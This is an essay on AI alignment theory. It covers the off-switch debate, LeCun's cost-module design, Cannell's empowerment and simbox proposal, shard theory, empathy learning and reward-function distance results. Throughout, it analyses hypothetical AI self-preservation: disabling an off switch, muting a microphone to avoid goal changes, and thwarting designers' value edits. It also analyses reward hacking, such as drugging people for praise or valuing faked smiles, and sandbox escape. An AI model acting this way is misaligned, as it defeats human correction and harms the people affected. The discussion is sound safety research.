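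Let the coffee be worth 1, let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off before it arrives, and let c be the value the robot loses by pressing the button. The robot expects 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and gets 1 − c if it presses it, so it presses whenever p is greater than c.

| Chance of being switched off (p) | Cost of pressing (c) | Leave the button | Press it | What the robot does |
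|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | Presses |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | Leaves it |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Presses |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | Leaves it |

Russell said that the robot would press however small the chance of being switched off. That is true only if c is zero, as in the first row. Zador objected that killing people would be risky because they would retaliate, which means that c is large. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms, which are a deliberate way to raise c. Whether the robot presses therefore depends on its circumstances as well as its goal, and later theorems on power-seeking are attempts to measure how common the circumstances that favor pressing are.

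A penalty for pressing the button deters the robot only from pressing it. The robot could instead lock the kitchen door, or tell the person that the coffee is nearly ready. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective. Zador gave a force field around the robot's off switch as an example of a harmless alternative. Russell answered that he wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

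Another of LeCun's replies was that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee. This is right, and it is a good reason to give machines small tasks that finish, but it helps less with goals that never finish, such as running a company. He also said that designers could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong. But for a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee, having its objective changed is much like being switched off, since either way the coffee may never arrive. If it foresees that someone is coming to ask for tea instead, it will have a reason to turn off its microphone. Hawkins asked why anyone would design a machine that ignores every request after the first, but a machine could end up doing this without anyone intending it.

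LeCun's most interesting reply was that instrumental subgoals, things wanted only as a means, are much weaker than hardwired objectives. He asked why, if this were wrong, orangutans don't try to dominate. But a solitary ape that lives on fruit has little to gain from ruling other apes, so its behavior doesn't show that instrumental subgoals are weak. People have no innate drive for banknotes, yet some work most of their waking hours to get them. For a learner that plans, a means can be worth nearly as much as the end it makes possible.

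The participants also disagreed about how often designers make mistakes. LeCun said that Facebook, where he then worked, had stopped maximizing clicks when that caused problems. Russell thought this proved his point, because capable people had put the wrong objective into a system that affected billions. But Facebook could correct the system because the software made no plans to resist correction.

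Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that part of the disagreement was about acceptable risk. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem of misaligned values, and Russell did not.

### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed a design that puts an AI's objectives in a separate module. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the design's six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module, which holds the objectives, scores those states for discomfort. The actor adjusts the sequence to reduce the total cost, takes the first action, and repeats the process. A short-term memory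 stores states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task.

In symbols, the actor looks for the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that minimize

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + C(s₃) + …

where the world model predicts each state from the one before: sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost, which LeCun (2022) labels "hard-wired drives and behaviors" in slides for an April talk, measures immediate discomfort and never learns. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost is a reward function and the critic is a value function, except that their signs are flipped because the agent minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward. This architecture is a brain-like AI with a steering subsystem, and LeCun agrees that the design of the intrinsic cost determines how the agent behaves.

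He suggests including human drives such as pain, hunger (a low battery, for a robot), curiosity, pleasure in human company and praise, and discomfort at people's pain. His case for safety therefore now depends on engineers choosing the right drives and writing them correctly, not on the absence of human drives.

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, doubts that anyone knows how to make an AI safe by leaving out human drives. He argues that hunger, pain and curiosity all give an AI reasons to escape control. An AI that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people may not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Treating the AI kindly wouldn't be enough, he says, because sociopaths feel hunger and pain too and don't reliably return kindness.

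The social drives should counteract this, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. He supposes that people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human in pain right now?" Engineers train a neural network to predict the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost module. An AI could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, so that they praised it constantly and felt no pain. It might also discover that videos with certain odd textures make the network output high scores. The critic's estimates could also be wrong for plans unlike anything the AI has tried, and a planner searching for low-cost plans will tend to find such errors.

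A commenter replied that the module would receive the world model's internal representations, not raw video. Byrnes conceded that this might make the network harder to fool. But people would then have to label representations they can't easily read. These representations would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the module that interprets them stayed fixed.

The fixed module also conflicts with LeCun's advice in 2019 that handlers should be able to change a machine's objectives quickly. In 2022 he made the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent drift towards bad behaviour, but that also stops handlers from correcting a bad objective. The configurator can modulate the intrinsic cost, which might allow some repairs but could also make the drives go wrong.

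LeCun has kept to the general plan since. His slides from March 2024 list planning to fulfil an objective and being controllable among the properties he wants in advanced AI (LeCun, 2024). *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, quotes him as saying that such a system, "by construction", must fulfil the goal people give it and obey its safety guardrails. This would be a real advance over systems that follow instructions only most of the time. But the guarantee covers the goal and guardrails as engineers write them, and in the heroin example, the AI does exactly what its written objective rewards.

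LeCun was still confident in October 2026, when Forlini (2026) interviewed him about recent incidents with rogue AI agents for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this. A leak explains how an agent could get out, but not why getting out served its goal. Later that month in Seoul, LeCun said that AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that progress will be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, according to Park (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. If he is right about the pace, engineers will have more chances to find a bad objective while they can still change it, but they will still need to know what to replace it with.

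### Systems that only predict

Hawkins's argument works best for a machine that only predicts what will happen and doesn't choose actions to bring about one outcome over another. Such a machine has no reason to seek money or survival. It could understand human values without being motivated by them or by any others, and its safety wouldn't depend on sharing them.

Bengio is now pursuing something like this. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, he launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an honest AI that can serve as a guardrail for other systems. Such a guardrail wouldn't need drives of its own. But an agent it supervised might search for plans that the guardrail wrongly judged safe, much as LeCun's AI might search for videos that fool its cost module.

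Byrnes was enthusiastic about purely predictive AI for a month or two around 2019, then lost enthusiasm. He decided that its safety guarantees were weaker than he had hoped, and that people would want robots and agents anyway. He also doubted that it could be competent enough. People solve hard problems partly by learning which ways of thinking work, such as breaking a problem into pieces or abandoning a dead end, and he thinks they learn this through reward. Developers of today's language models likewise first train them to predict text, then use rewards to make them better at solving problems.

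A predictor can also become part of an agent. In LeCun's design, the world model is a predictor, and only the actor and the cost module turn its predictions into plans. Someone who had built a harmless world model could add those two parts later, and would then have to decide what the cost module should measure.

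## The view that learning in human surroundings supplies human values

Some researchers think that a learner's surroundings shape its values more than its reward function does. People start life with fairly crude drives and develop elaborate values, and most of their learning along the way happens around other people. If an AI learned as people do, and among people, it might develop similar values even with a different reward function. Jacob Cannell, the founders of shard theory and the neuroscience blogger Beren Millidge have each given reasons that would support this hope. Their reasons differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to the others.

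### Cannell on convergent drives

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Cannell argues that what a learning system becomes depends on the objective it optimizes, its architecture and the environment it learns in. He thinks engineers have little choice about the architecture, because brains are already about as efficient as physics allows and any good design will end up resembling them. They have almost as little choice about the main objective. The remaining factor is the environment, which he expects to be human because AI will learn human languages and absorb human knowledge.

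Cannell makes the surprising claim that any highly intelligent system will have curiosity and empowerment as its main drives. He starts from the fact that a learner rarely gets direct feedback on how well it is doing. The brain receives no measure of reproductive success, for example, and an infant that had to wait for one would learn nothing in the meantime. But nearly all distant goals require the same things early on, such as knowledge, skill and a range of options. Animals could therefore evolve to seek those things directly, and Cannell expects that engineers will have to design AI systems to do the same. In effect, the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts an agent will plan to pursue become part of its reward function.

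Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a universal alternative to goals that somebody has to design and adjust for each case. They defined it as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to its own senses. Cannell describes an empowerment drive as one that maximizes the mutual information between actions and later observations:

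I(A; O) = Σ p(a, o) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)]

Here a is an action, o is a later observation, and the sum runs over every pair of the two. The fraction is the probability of an observation after a particular action, divided by its overall probability. If the action doesn't change that probability, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Empowerment is the highest value I(A; O) can reach as the agent varies how often it picks each action.

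Suppose an agent stands in a hall with four doors and can try any one of them.

| What is behind the doors | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four different rooms | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Three different rooms, because two doors lead to the same one | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Nothing, because all four are locked | 0 bits |
| A room that chance picks afresh each time, whichever door the agent tries | 0 bits |

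In the last case, a lot happens to the agent, but the agent controls none of it. The formula has no term for people, food or pain, which is why Cannell thinks it could drive learning in any body and any world. A person with savings, friends and a second language can bring about a wider range of futures than a person without them, so the same drive could account for much of human ambition.

Cannell says that empowerment alone is unsafe. An animal with no other drive would pile up food and power and rarely use any of it for sex or children. He thinks evolution had to correct for this, and that love was one of the corrections.

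An empowerment drive may also conflict with learning from one's surroundings. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports a proof by David Abel that no agent can maximize both its empowerment and its plasticity, roughly how much its observations shape its actions. Cannell's AI would need a lot of both, since it is supposed to seek control over its surroundings and also be shaped by them. The theorem rules out only maximizing both, so a compromise might be good enough, as it presumably is in children.

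### From selfish to altruistic

An AI that has to cooperate and compete with others must learn to predict them, so it will build models of what they want. Cannell therefore regards an understanding of human values as something "we get for free". To make the AI care about those values, he would gradually replace its utility function, the quantity it is trying to maximize, with a weighted average of its models of other people's utilities. In symbols, the design comes to something like this:

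U = (1 − λ)E + λ(w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …)

E is the agent's own empowerment, U₁, U₂ and so on are its models of what other people want, and the weights w set how much each person counts. The number λ rises from 0 to 1 as the agent grows up. Suppose that taking a shared tool would raise the agent's empowerment by 3 and lower the weighted total for its neighbours by 2. The agent takes the tool if 3(1 − λ) is greater than 2λ, which is true until λ reaches 0.6.

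The hard part is the wiring, because the agent's models of other people don't exist when it starts to learn and could form anywhere among billions of connections. Cannell thinks that evolution solved the same problem through what he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An old part of the brain contains a crude innate detector. The cortex then learns a much better concept of the same thing, which tends to be active at the same time as the detector. This correlation lets the old circuit find the new concept and connect to it. For sexual attraction, the crude detector might respond to simple human-like shapes and to symmetry. The procedure can go wrong if early experience is unusual, as when a gosling hatches in front of a person and follows that person around.

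Engineers could take a shortcut that evolution couldn't by raising some agents in a simulation, using inspection tools to find the circuits that model what other agents want, and installing a trimmed copy of them in the next generation as its detector. These new agents would start out selfish, because they need some motive to learn before they know that anyone else exists, but altruism would take over by the end of their development. Cannell expects this altruism to aim largely at other people's empowerment, which is easier to estimate than their particular wishes.

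He admits that the handover is tricky to balance. Timing is a further difficulty, because an agent that wants power for itself and can foresee that its designers will soon make it want power for others has a reason to stop them, much as the coffee robot had a reason to avoid hearing a request for tea. The handover therefore has to come after the agent can model people well but before it can work out what its designers are doing.

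Cannell proposes keeping the agents ignorant by raising them in "simboxes", simulated worlds with no advanced technology, where they would lack even the concept of a computer. Human judges would rate how the agents treated one another, but the agents would never receive the ratings, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. In one test, an agent that has won supreme power must either die to revive everyone else or keep its power and leave them dead. Cannell would also avoid worlds in which the agents believe in a judgement after death, because they might then behave well for the reward.

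Byrnes thinks simboxes are an excellent extra layer of protection, but he worries that an agent that has never heard of computers may change when it learns about them, so a method that produces kind agents in the simulation could produce unkind ones outside it. Cannell replied that people born in the year 2000 are about as kind as people born 2,000 years earlier, and that a good alignment method should be at least as robust as the human brain. That seems a reasonable standard, but the simulation would have trouble testing whether a given method meets it.

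### How much empowerment explains

Byrnes thinks that empowerment explains much less of human nature than Cannell does. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* describes one of their unresolved disputes, about landscape pictures. Young children from different countries tend to prefer photographs of savannas with trees, and people in many countries like paintings with water in them. Byrnes suspects that these preferences come from an innate reaction. An animal that had to learn by trial and error which habitats are dangerous would often die from its first mistake, and the brainstem could easily reward some simple visual pattern that good habitats share. Cannell thinks a drive for information is enough to explain the preferences, since a view of a river changes with the light and the weather and suggests somewhere to explore. Byrnes replies that there is almost no new information in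 a river view someone has had for three years, if no boat or animal ever appears in it.

Byrnes also doubts that a baby could work out what would empower it. Lock picks, for example, give you more options in a city, unless the police search you, but are extra weight on a mountain. Byrnes also notes that newborn bats constantly flap their arms and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age, and infers that babies of each species have innate drives to practise particular movements. Cannell replied that a learner only has to estimate its options from what it knows at the time, and that the newborns move differently because a bat's arms are built for flapping and a human baby's short arms for flailing.

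Cannell supported his view with a story about his own dog and cat, which have invented a chasing game. The cat has learned that it can do very little when the dog pins it down, so it runs for high furniture. Cannell thought a general dislike of having few options explained this better than a list of innate drives would. He thought only the animals' restraint needed a more specific explanation. The cat doesn't fully extend its claws and neither animal bites hard, which he suggested was probably the animal equivalent of empathy. So even in his own example, empowerment doesn't explain the gentleness.

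On the question most relevant to AI, Byrnes and Cannell agree that the social instincts should be built in. When Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, Cannell said that this sounded reasonable. Cannell also accepts that engineers could build a capable AI without any circuit for altruism, and regrets that some researchers don't seem to care about including one. He expects fewer social instincts than Byrnes does and is more hopeful that existing neuroscience will show how to build them in. Byrnes thinks most of that literature doesn't address the questions he needs answered.

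Human surroundings therefore have a smaller role in Cannell's plan than his summary suggests. They give the AI an understanding of people and a set of possible ambitions. He argues that alien values would require an alien cultural history, which nobody is likely to create soon, so the first AIs will mostly have values from within the wide human range. But that range includes the values of people who wanted to rule the world, and an AI isn't much safer because its reasons for seeking power are familiar. Byrnes also pointed out that a developer could add a bank-balance reward to a curiosity drive. Cannell agreed that this would be disastrous, but said that general drives such as curiosity would still explain most of what such an AI did.

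Even if the handover to altruism works, Byrnes questions whether empowerment is the right thing to want for people. People want money and influence partly so they can use them for fun, beauty and friendship, and using them up leaves fewer options. An AI that cared only about humanity's future options would prefer that people never used them up. It might even alter people so that they no longer wanted to. For example, if automatic contracts coordinated people better than trust does, the AI might introduce the contracts and remove people's feelings of trust and friendship.

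Cannell replied that engineers could have the AI maximize people's empowerment as of 2048, so that it wouldn't care how they used it in 2049. They could also have it learn people's short-term wants directly, and give it a conservative idea of what counts as human so that it wouldn't change people much. Byrnes accepted that a fixed date would remove this particular problem. But the other proposals require the AI to have and care about a fairly good model of what people value, and empowerment was attractive largely because it seemed to make most of that unnecessary.

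### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory in 2022, argue that the genome can't hardwire many of our values. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but they can't easily build one that responds to the thought of death, because each person forms that concept during life, in neurons whose location the genome doesn't determine. In Pope and Turner's view, the genome supplies crude rewards that depend on simple signals, and people develop the values it can't hardwire through learning.

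*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry. The brain then assigns credit to the thoughts that led to this reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke, and the person becomes more likely to have those thoughts in similar situations. After enough repetitions, the person has a friendship "shard", a learned influence on decisions that certain contexts activate. In this theory, a person's values are the whole collection of their shards, and different shards may influence their decisions at a party and at work.

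The theory covers machines too. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes the theory's aim as explaining how a reinforcement learner's rewards systematically relate to the values it learns. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced the theory as an approach focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

If Pope and Turner are right, there is some reason for optimism about an AI with a different reward function. Human values grew out of crude rewards, so an AI might need only a rough match to the human reward function, together with the right experiences. Partial success would also be worth something. An AI with a single goal has either a good one or a bad one, but a mind with many shards could have a shard of concern for people that affects its decisions alongside the others.

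Byrnes accepts the premise about the genome but adds that simple hardwired rules can still have specific effects. For example, the human brainstem seems to have a face detector, which just detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Genes can build that, and it is enough to direct a baby's attention to people.

The example of the friend's smile depends on a circuit that makes smiles rewarding. In an AI without one, the smile produces no prediction error, so the AI has nothing to assign credit for. An AI with a sales reward might learn to value customers' smiles, but only as a sign of coming sales. Shard theory explains how friendship could grow from a social reward, but not how it could grow without one.

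It is also unclear how closely an AI's reward function would have to match the human one for the AI to learn human values. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for each smile it sees. At first, smiles and happiness nearly always occur together, so it might split the credit and value each at 0.5. Then it finds an app that puts a smile on every face in its camera feed. The app delivers the full reward whether or not anyone is happy, so the AI comes to value smiles more. When it cheers up somebody whose mouth it can't see, it gets no reward and comes to value happiness less. With enough experience of this kind, it will value only the sight of smiles.

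Most people would not want an app like that to replace a friend. Shard theorists can say that by the time people can fool their own reward circuitry, they have already come to care about the friend, and they avoid the app for the friend's sake. Someone who refuses an addictive drug protects a learned value in the same way. This is the best argument that a rough match could be enough, but it works only if the AI acquires the right value before it finds the shortcut.

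ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences such as reflection, which may make the learning of values less tied to particular contexts than Pope and Turner suggest. For example, someone might decide on reflection to be honest with everyone and not only with friends. Reflection could also lead an AI to be as kind to strangers as it is to its teachers, or to bargain as hard with its teachers as it does with strangers.

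Twin studies suggest that genes account for part of the difference between people's values, but this doesn't necessarily refute the theory, since genes could have that effect by adjusting the crude rewards. A more basic weakness is that the theory is still vague. One reader of the original posts asked how many neurons make up a shard and whether the number changes over time, and another said that answering this would require a mathematical description of shards. We would also need one to say how much the rewards could differ before the AI's values went wrong.

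### Empathy by generalization

Millidge has argued that empathy arises when a learned reward model generalizes from oneself to others. A reward model is the part of a learner that predicts how rewarding a situation will be. Someone who has cut their hand learns to predict pain from their own mental picture of a cut hand. When they see another person cut a hand, they form a similar picture, so the reward model again predicts pain and they wince, even though they aren't hurt.

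Any brain-like AI would have something like a reward model, and learned models generalize to similar cases without anyone arranging it. If human empathy comes from this kind of generalization, some concern for others would come with the learning algorithm. That would cast doubt on Byrnes's premise that caring about others depends on particular innate drives.

But the wince is a wrong prediction, because the reward model predicts pain and none arrives. A learner that can distinguish its own injuries from other people's will be corrected each time, and a small calculation shows the effect. Let the model's prediction be the sum of two weights, h and k. The weight h counts whenever anyone's hand is hurt, and k counts only when the hand belongs to someone else. An injury to the learner's own hand gives a reward of −1, and an injury to someone else's gives 0. After each event, every weight that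 counted moves by half of the prediction error. The learner starts with experience of only its own injuries, so h = −1 and k = 0. After that, other people's injuries and its own alternate.

| Injury to someone else | h before | k before | Predicted reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Second | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Third | −0.81 | 0.63 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
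| Fourth | −0.86 | 0.72 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

At first the learner reacts to another person's injury exactly as it would to its own. By the fourth time, the reaction has shrunk by 86 per cent, and it keeps shrinking towards zero while the learner's fear for its own hand recovers to full strength. If the learner could not tell whose hand it was, there would be no k, and its reaction to other people's injuries would settle at about −0.67. This kind of empathy lasts only while the learner confuses itself with others, and an intelligent AI would have little trouble telling itself apart from them.

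People can tell the difference too, yet many of them keep wincing all their lives. A defender of Millidge's argument could suggest that the reward model learns mostly in childhood and then becomes fixed, or that it represents injuries too coarsely to record whose hand is hurt. Both are possible in a brain, but engineers might build an AI whose reward model keeps learning, or represents injuries in more detail, because it would make better predictions. The other explanation is that people receive a real reward signal when they see someone suffer. In that case the prediction is correct and the reaction lasts, but the signal is an innate social drive, which Byrnes said was necessary.

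Even if empathy that comes from generalization lasted, an AI with a different reward function could feel it for the wrong things. Generalization can extend only what the learner has already learned to like or dislike, so an AI that never feels pain has no prediction of pain to extend to anyone else. If it disliked having a low battery, it might be troubled by the sight of another robot with a low battery but not by a hungry child.

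Discomfort at seeing others suffer also falls short of kindness. It gives the learner a reason to make the unpleasant sight go away, which it can do by helping or by looking elsewhere. People who can't bear to see animals suffer sometimes help them and sometimes just avoid films about slaughterhouses.

### Values from culture

In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge argues that culture plays a large part in forming values. He proposes that human values are primarily linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns mostly by absorbing language. On this account, a child learns the concept of justice by hearing people use the word thousands of times, in praise, complaint and argument, and gradually associating it with other things, rather than by working it out from hunger and pain. Millidge warns that the proposal goes well beyond the evidence and is almost certainly wrong in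 many of its details.

The view nevertheless explains differences in values that an account based only on drives can miss. Two people with similar drives can disagree about whether eating pork is wicked because they grew up in different religions. If values are concepts that a learner can pick up from language, an AI could pick them up too, as language models trained on human text seem to have done to some extent.

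But Millidge also says that low-level rewards help to bind these concepts to behaviour. A learner can pick up the concept of revenge from language as easily as the concept of mercy, so it still needs something to determine which concepts motivate it.

Byrnes thinks people imitate those they admire, and take on their values, in large part because of approval reward, which is the reward a person gets from thinking that someone they like or admire feels good about them. People are less likely to copy those they find annoying, and may deliberately do the opposite. If Byrnes is right, people pass on their culture largely through an innate social drive. An AI without that drive could live in the same culture and learn all about it, but would have no particular reason to adopt its values.

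### Raising an AI in a loving family

The most popular form of the view, still current, is that people should raise an AI as they would a child, with affection and firm limits. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a 2026 review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, accepts the comparison of AI to a child but disagrees with De Kai about who the parents are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued against this view in 2008 using the plot of an old television show. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialize to pass through asteroids. They tear out the lever that triggers this and take it to their own ship, which can then dematerialize too. Yudkowsky uses the name "detached lever fallacy" for the mistake of expecting a lever to work without the machinery behind it. In his analogy, a loving upbringing is the lever, and it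 works on human children because evolution gave them a great deal of machinery that responds to it. Because nearly every child has this machinery, people overlook it and notice the upbringing, which varies from family to family.

He supports this with a point from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything that an always furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and grow fur in response. In the same way, a mind that becomes kind if its parents are kind is more complicated than a mind that is simply kind. An engineer who doesn't know how to build the simpler mind can't expect to get the more complicated one by accident. Children also do more than copy what is around them, since those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a new language with a full grammar.

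One reader objected that general abilities can be simpler than specific ones. A creature that can multiply any two numbers is simpler to specify than one that can multiply 7 by 8 but not 6 by 13, and a general learner needs no separate mechanism for each language it might hear. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's rule as applied to skills and knowledge, which a learner will acquire because they help it get almost any kind of reward. But kindness to someone who can never repay it helps only a learner that finds kindness rewarding. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether a grown AI would at least depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it would do so in whatever way its programmers had arranged.

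Byrnes argues that a loving family isn't enough to produce human values, since a rock raised in one wouldn't acquire them, and wolves and chimpanzees don't become human in one either. More careful advocates of the view accept this. Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 that engineers should work out the human social instincts and install them before giving the AI a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing but doubts it is practical. Computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons, so even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running things in parallel, an AI could live through 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing also required 5,000 hours of real-time conversation with people, that would take about seven months, and developers who skipped the conversations would finish far ahead. Byrnes suggests that an AI with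 social instincts might instead learn mostly by watching videos of people, which engineers can speed up.

Continual learning throughout an AI's use limits what any upbringing can achieve, because programmers who choose the AI's childhood can't also choose the world it will work in afterwards. Byrnes compares these programmers to parents whose children behave well at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better.

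The learning rule used for the light and the juice shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI's teachers reward it for sharing until it values sharing at 1, and nobody rewards sharing after it leaves them. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded occasion removes a tenth of the remaining value, so the value falls below 0.5 after 7 occasions and below 0.1 after 22. An AI with a social drive would still get a reward when sharing pleased someone. Byrnes therefore suggests, as a first approximation, that designers who want an AI to stay kind after long experience of the world should think about its reward function and mostly forget about its childhood.

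He regards this as too simple, though. People from very different cultures and religions have systematically different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in Romanian orphanages did children lasting harm. Perhaps everyone would settle into the way of life that best suited their innate drives if they had unlimited time to try them all. But an AI might do something irreversible before then, based on the values it had at the time. It could also rewrite its own code far more easily than a person can alter a brain. If it was attached to the desires it had formed in childhood, it could make them permanent before later experience changed them, whether its teachers had raised it well or badly.

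## How much a difference in reward matters in theory

Nobody has worked out how closely an AI's reward function would have to match the human one for the AI to learn human values. Researchers in reinforcement learning have made progress on the simpler problem of comparing two reward functions. They study when the best policy for one is also the best for the other, and how much reward an agent loses, as measured by the first, if it follows the best policy for the second. Most of their results are about an optimal agent, which always finds the policy with the highest expected reward, so its reward function determines what it pursues. Real learners don't always find that policy, and two of them can pursue different things even with the same reward function.

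### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner towards a goal, a practice called reward shaping, but this can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which an added reward changes the best behavior. An agent travels along a short road, receiving −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step forward, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and without discounting it earns more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

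Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never causes this trouble:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and Φ (phi) is a potential, any number the designer chooses to assign to each state. A potential works like height on a hill. On Klassen's road, the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, so a step back now loses the 3 that the step forward gained, and going in circles earns nothing extra.

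The same cancelling happens on any route. Suppose an agent can walk from home to the office in three steps, past either a café and a bridge or a park and a station. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potentials be 4 for home, 10 for the café, 6 for the bridge, 2 for the park, 8 for the station and 0 for the office, where the trip ends. The extra rewards, discounted back to the start, are:

| Step | Café and bridge | Park and station |
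|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 4 = −3 |
| 2 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 6 − 10) = −3.5 | 0.5 × (0.5 × 8 − 2) = 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 × (0.5 × 0 − 6) = −1.5 | 0.25 × (0.5 × 0 − 8) = −2 |
| Total | −4 | −4 |

Both routes lose exactly 4, the potential of the starting point, so whichever route was better before is still better. In symbols, the three terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

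The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The last term is zero if the task ends in a state with zero potential, and it shrinks towards zero if the task never ends. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect.

The two agents would still have different value functions. Klassen shows that shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so the agent with the extra rewards might rate the café far below the park while its twin rated them equally. Someone comparing their value functions could easily conclude that the agents had different values, although they would make the same choices. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several standard learning methods, these extra rewards have the same effect on learning as starting with different guesses about value.

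A reward that looks like sympathy could take this form by accident. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a programmer sets Φ to a neighbour's welfare, intending to reward the AI whenever the neighbour's life improves. The AI raises the neighbour's welfare from 0 to 10, and it stays there. The AI gets 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 at once, but 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on every later step, and the discounted sum of those losses is −9. The gain and the losses cancel, so the term gives the AI no reason to help. Removing γ from the term is a very small change, but it would give the AI a reason to help, because the AI would then receive 10 at once and lose nothing afterwards.

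Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse, that an added reward without the potential form changes the best policy in some environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. These changes are a narrow class, which doesn't include replacing rewards for satisfying hunger and sympathy with a reward for increasing a bank balance.

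### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Subtracting one reward function from another is not a reliable way to measure how far apart they are, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 changes its numbers greatly but none of the agent's choices. If all the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses every preference.

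Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, which avoids both mistakes. It first strips out any potential-based shaping. It then takes a broad sample of transitions, meaning a state, an action and the state that follows, and calculates the correlation ρ (rho) between the rewards that the two functions give them. The distance is

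D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 when the rewards correlate perfectly, about 0.71 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are opposite. They also proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong reward function:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

‖R‖ is roughly the typical size of a single reward. K is at least 1, and is larger if the best policies spend their time on transitions that are rare in the sample.

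The limit guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, the most favourable K, and a distance of 0.01, the agent can lose up to 16 typical rewards. By comparison, receiving a typical reward at every step would give it a total of 100 after discounting. Even this limit requires a correlation of 0.9998. At a correlation of 0.98, the limit is 160, which is more than that total. K can also be enormous. In a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions, sampled evenly, the only general guarantee is that a K of 10 million is big enough. Actual losses will often be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

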